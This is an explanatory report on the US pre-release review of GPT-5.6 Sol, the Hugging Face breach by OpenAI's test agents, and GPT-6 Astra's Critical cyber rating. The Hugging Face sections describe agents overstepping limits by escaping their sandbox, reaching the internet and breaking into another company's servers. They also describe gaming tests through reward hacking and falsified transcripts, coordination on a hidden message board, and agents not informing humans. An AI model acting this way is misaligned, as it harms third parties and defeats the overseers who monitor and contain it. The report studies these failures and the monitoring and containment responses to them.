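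## GPT-5.6 Sol, a release limited at the US government's request

OpenAI opened a preview of its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026, two weeks after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. OpenAI would have preferred a wider launch, but the White House had asked it to start with a small group. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, along with two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna.

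### The executive order of 2 June

The government had become more interested in testing that spring. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House also planned an executive order on testing, but postponed the signing over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The version that President Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

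The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, 60 days to develop the benchmark. The definition does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Commerce Department, which includes the testing centre CAISI, has only a consulting role.

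The same agencies had to design a framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order's text places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to those partners, although press reports usually describe them as a review before public release. A covered model would therefore go to the government first, then to the partners and then to everyone else. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last.

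Taking part is voluntary. The order's section on frontier models says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that companies could enforce in court.

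A separate part of the order deals with repairing software. It directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so participants don't duplicate each other's work, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which patches are most urgent.

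The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritising flaws, but gave no figures. Better coordination could reduce the duplicate reports that Anthropic found in its own disclosure programme. It would do less to relieve the shortage of people to write patches, which was the bigger problem for open-source maintainers.

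### How the preview worked

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release. A source told Axios that they intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do, and had been discussing the release with them since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Accounts of who chose the customers differ. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes a group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds more like notification than approval. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company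 sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but that they couldn't share how the White House was approving customers. All three accounts could be true if the feedback worked as a veto. OpenAI had little reason to test whether it could ignore the feedback, since Anthropic had lost its newest products two weeks earlier.

OpenAI accepted the limit as the best way to reach a general release within weeks. But it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

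OpenAI's own tests had placed Sol below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, the benchmark built from patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave this uncertainty, along with the government's request, as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

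OpenAI also tightened its safeguards. As Sol writes an answer, classifiers check it for cyber and biological misuse. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model evaluates the conversation and either releases or withholds the output. Flagged requests can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who asks similar questions. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. During the preview, it also wanted to learn how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. The twenty or so selected partners could reveal obvious problems, but they were a poor sample of the people who would use Sol after its general release.

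CAISI ran the government's evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve (Quartz, 2026). He said OpenAI had made "many changes" as a result but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much safer the extra 13 days made the model. Altman supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

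Shortly before the general release, OpenAI expanded the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI said US government leaders had given their approval. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom.

The official was right about the order, which requires no permission. But according to Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval from government agencies. If that report is accurate, the process was only formally voluntary.

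### The unpublished framework and the accord

The White House presented the finished framework to a few companies on 4 August. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Officials from several agencies would review the models, which would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

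The White House did not let companies keep, scan or photograph a copy of the framework, so they are essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two weeks before the meeting.

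On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

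1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

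The third and fourth layers would fill gaps in many companies' safety frameworks, which scored badly on internal audit and on who is responsible for risk. But none of the four gives the government a say in when a company releases a model. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, so testing before release remained voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". The text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

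### Who should be able to stop a release

Amodei had already asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that companies should have to safety-test frontier models, as aircraft makers must test new planes, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The tests would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

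Anthropic had previously campaigned mainly for transparency laws. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could have imposed pointless work and still missed the real risks. He thinks Mythos Preview changed this by showing that the danger to cybersecurity was real. He also wants to limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

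Those protections matter because Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Anthropic was fighting the government in court. Officials may have had good technical reasons for treating Fable 5 and Sol differently, but if they negotiate each release privately, a company can't easily tell whether they are responding to its model or its politics.

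The administration prefers voluntary testing. The order's opening section attributes American success to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and Trump argues the companies should police themselves. A voluntary system can start quickly and change as models do, whereas a law may take Congress years. OpenAI went from preview to general release in less than half the 30 days the order allows for review. But this speed depends on officials and executives getting along, and neither side has to treat the next model the same way.

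Some opponents of strong regulation think the informal system is worse than a formal one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who calls it a "de facto licensing regime" that may prove more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants more oversight but made a similar complaint about the preview: "No law. No process. No oversight." She sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move the work to a civilian agency.

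The shared objection is that case-by-case decisions are unpredictable. A developer can't plan a launch around a threshold it doesn't know, and smaller labs worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Amodei's computing-power threshold would be easier to plan for, because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use. But that threshold could miss a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking, and the NSA's benchmark is better suited to catching such a model.

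Publishing the classified tests could help attackers or let developers train for them, but that doesn't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, argued in August that the White House could withhold the sensitive details and still publish the definition of a covered model. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the framework to be published, partly because Congress was considering its own rules.

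Foreign users have even less certainty. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool computing resources with their neighbours. A guarantee would help only if it bound the US government as well as the developer, and the June order contains no such commitment.

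### What a review before release can miss

In the same August 2026 paper, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that rules about public release neglect how organisations deploy and contain models. Their main example is the Hugging Face incident, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and also involved Sol. They object to saying that the models had "gone rogue", because this draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. In their view, the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits.

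This goes a little too far, since nobody had told the models to attack another company. But the argument about containment holds even if the models' behaviour was misaligned. Organisations can isolate their own systems better without waiting for better models or a law.

Tests by UK AISI in July support the argument. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions that targeted real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber classifiers. OpenAI had strengthened Sol's safeguards for its general release the same month, but they could do little in a test that ran without some of them. The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

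Reviews before release are still worthwhile, because a general release gives a model to far more people than any test does, including people who want to misuse it. The August framework also partly addresses internal use by limiting employees' access during the review. But companies submit nearly finished models, which their staff may already have been testing and using for months. The accord's first layer applies during training, though it relies on each company to enforce it. Amodei's proposal would require companies to report serious incidents promptly and to have models tested for loss of control, but the power to block a release would not by itself stop a developer from running a dangerous model internally.

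## The Hugging Face incident, a containment failure during testing

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they had escaped from their isolated test environment a few days earlier. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until 20 July. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general release on 9 July. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI had built for Sol's customers.

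### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permission to contact the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on Sol.

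The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
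| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents taking ExploitGym, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service, and OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
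| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other online services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

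Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when the system it uses to sort through security signals with language models flagged the compromise. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Elastic, a security company that summarised Hugging Face's later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets.

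OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the company's agents had saved. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced because of the attack.

### Why testing a model can be riskier than selling it

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers because refusals would have made its models score below their full ability. A company that trusted such a low score might release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

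The same preparations make the test dangerous. OpenAI set the agents to work on exploits, let some of them run for days, and gave some far more computing effort than its customers can buy. With the other safeguards gone, containment depended mostly on the sandbox and the network around it. The test was meant to measure how well the models could break such software, so OpenAI had to choose its containment before it knew how strong that containment needed to be.

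But measuring maximum ability doesn't require removing every safeguard. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin the test, but chain-of-thought monitoring can run without interfering. An instruction to stay within the assigned systems shouldn't prevent a model from attacking its target either. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these tests. OpenAI could have removed its safeguards against misuse and kept more of those against misaligned action.

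In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic scanned 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, which it found later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

### What encouraged the agents to cheat

OpenAI traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. If a model cheats and the grader doesn't notice, the training makes cheating more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model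 and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task. OpenAI adds that it is hard to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in training, because users often want an agent to find a clever shortcut.

Many of the tasks in ExploitGym may have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. The longer they were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board.

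The agents had also learned to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official communication tool, and it believes this led some agents to look for other ways to communicate when they didn't have the tool. This behavior was rare in training, but training reinforced it. The more serious cases rose sharply over the run that OpenAI reviewed.

On the message board, agents also took on one another's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

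Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's first notice, in July, had described the attack as a search for the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this work did not improve their scores.

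### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, which gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group.

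The agents' instructions were to use one specified flaw in each target program, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Some raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. OpenAI's account includes several agents that refused to take part or objected to a particular tactic. Wijk and colleagues also found a few such cases, including a veto on a plan to email a dataset's owner, but their figures suggest that refusal was unusual. In all the transcripts, they found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human what was happening, and none of those agents did.

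The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. They deliberately inserted false outputs into at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. They were nearly always trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. The false outputs the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use different records from those the investigators received. Outsiders need a clear answer on this, because a monitor that reads altered records can miss what the agents did.

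OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, Wijk and colleagues. Six closely matched questions the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier problems in training, the break-in at OpenAI itself, or how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents' messages and reasoning strongly support the general picture, but the exact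 counts are less certain.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which partly fills this gap, but outsiders still can't judge whether better wording would have helped.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before July. A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to agents taking ExploitGym and decided that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although others at the company had already seen it.

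Those leaders treated the outage as a security problem. They had the service rebuilt, removed the credentials that agents had been using, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day by a different route. The repair had fixed the flaw but did not change the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI concedes that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it is still reviewing how staff handled them.

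Since the incident, OpenAI has required high-risk code from models to run in stronger sandboxes, behind two independent sets of network controls, so that a single failure shouldn't let the code escape. It also regularly uses its own models to attack these defences. OpenAI paused some training while it made the changes, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools.

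It also now sends the most serious alerts to security and research staff at any hour, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having high-level access across several groups of servers, so a response within half an hour could have prevented most of the damage. The new rule also addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff correctly identified what was happening but let it continue. It still depends on a monitor flagging the activity as serious, and on staff following the rule even when it delays their work.

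### Would the usual safeguards have been enough?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. It also estimates that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

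Both figures come from OpenAI, and the investigators from METR and Redwood did not check them. The technical report describes the first as a result of preliminary experiments. Even if that figure is right, a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running at once, because an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

The monitoring estimate is for the system OpenAI was using in late August, after the company had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The July version might have done worse, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Still, the estimates are a good reason to run these safeguards during tests, since even a much smaller benefit would justify them.

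### Other incidents, and a bill to force shutdowns

By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Some came to light only because outsiders found them. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had not disclosed the edits because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached a dozen more websites. A week later, OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure framework. In these cases, unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls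 Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Four more followed on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. In June, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

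OpenAI had been disclosing security breaches quickly while treating other misbehaviour as a research matter. SiliconANGLE reported that the company found this distinction harder to maintain, and that the industry had no standard for reporting misaligned actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's legal reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model that led the attack.

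Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (TechSpot, 2026).

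A shutdown power would have done little in July. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and did so once it understood what was happening. Until then, neither it nor the government knew there was anything to stop. The duty to report incidents might have helped more, if it had applied to what staff saw in May and June. The definition of lost control also seems very broad, since agents often do risky things that nobody intended, and most of these don't call for a government order.

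### A warning shot or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the outside investigators went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the incident matters because a large group of agents organised an attack that no human wanted, and because more capable models could do far worse.

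Woodward and Rogoyski argue instead that people had failed to isolate the test environment, and much of OpenAI's report supports this. Many research jobs shared the same credentials, and the agents could use a supporting service that was connected to the internet. At least one machine had a recently disclosed flaw. Staff received a correct alert but let the test continue. These are familiar security failings, and OpenAI writes that basic measures such as limiting access and separating systems remain as vital as ever.

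These failings largely explain how far the agents got, but not why they tried. Their instructions limited them to particular targets, but they acknowledged that they were exceeding those limits and started again after OpenAI repaired the service. Training had rewarded similar behaviour. The agents also relied partly on zero-days, which OpenAI could not have patched in advance, although more independent barriers might still have stopped the agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

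The warning is therefore justified, although people can easily read too much into it. The agents broke into another company to get a better score on a test, and the evidence doesn't show that they were seeking power or freedom from human control. But a model with the same skills and a more harmful goal could have done much more damage with the same access. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these agents would have gone further under different circumstances, which would be worth testing in a more secure sandbox.

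## GPT-6 Astra, the first release of a model rated Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Less than two months before the release, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a Critical model if the company's leaders decide that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and after release.

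### From the first warning to the release

On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day, while still testing the model. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, but its staff continued to use the model.

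OpenAI had already slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training. During the pause it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. On that date, a significant number of Astra workloads did not yet meet the new security rules, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It held back its largest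 planned training run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, then restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

The longest delay therefore affected future versions of Astra more than the released version, since the large run was meant for the future ones. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published its original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed.

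OpenAI now also requires models in the Astra class to pass a set of alignment tests before its own staff can use them as coding agents, and it restricts their use for a period after that. The company encrypts the models' saved weights and limits who can access them.

Some people were unimpressed by the slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution", but points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins by its own models during testing. Axios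 added that neither company was actually stopping.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. The company paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. In its defence, in August it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical and was still writing stricter requirements. But OpenAI published its general requirements for a Critical model on 1 September, in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. They require safeguards to "robustly prevent" serious misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous misaligned actions, but include no number for either.

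### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's usual hacking tests had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish a High model from a Critical one. On ExploitBench, the public benchmark of patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this score, because the flaws were public before the model's training ended. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

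The company therefore built an internal version from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine, all of which became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers. The published results are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives verified defenders, so an ordinary customer would get less help.

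The best evidence comes from tests against widely used software with its defences in place. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and told it to find and exploit new flaws. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends. This matters because the Critical threshold is about what a model can do without human intervention.

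Astra took 29 hours to build a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control in less than 12 hours.

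The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and on long simulated attacks. The table combines the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with results from two of OpenAI's other tests.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Analyse programs without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
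| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software of the kinds used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and devices | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with several stages | 59% | 27% |
| Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Avoid defences | 52% | 51% |

The Sandbox Bench result matters for containment because some of the software in the benchmark is similar to what OpenAI uses to isolate code. The company says it has further barriers behind these components.

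Irregular's findings are strong but don't fully match the Critical rating. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one browser test, Astra took control of the affected process, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Irregular's labels also seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for these models, since Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy and 17% of those labelled hard.

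OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the company's experts described success against one browser and one operating system. A developer trying to avoid the rating could have argued that two targets are not many. OpenAI's stricter reading was sensible because underrating Astra would have been much more dangerous than spending extra money on safeguards.

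### The UK's tests in December

Three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided better evidence about attacks carried out from start to finish. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated corporate network. No model had finished the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than that network, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

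GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

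The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real security team might have noticed an intrusion that lasted five hours, and Irregular had found almost no improvement in Astra's ability to evade defences. The tests also can't measure how hard it would be to get the version on public sale to carry out such an attack.

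Even so, the results support OpenAI's September rating, because they cover end-to-end attacks on a hardened target, the part of the threshold for which OpenAI had published the least evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the institute's harder test networks, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

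### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI put most of its new effort against misuse into training Astra to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had other AI models write these prompts to get past its earlier models, so Sol's low score is partly due to how the company built the test. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training, which is some evidence that Astra learned to refuse more than the jailbreaks it was trained on.

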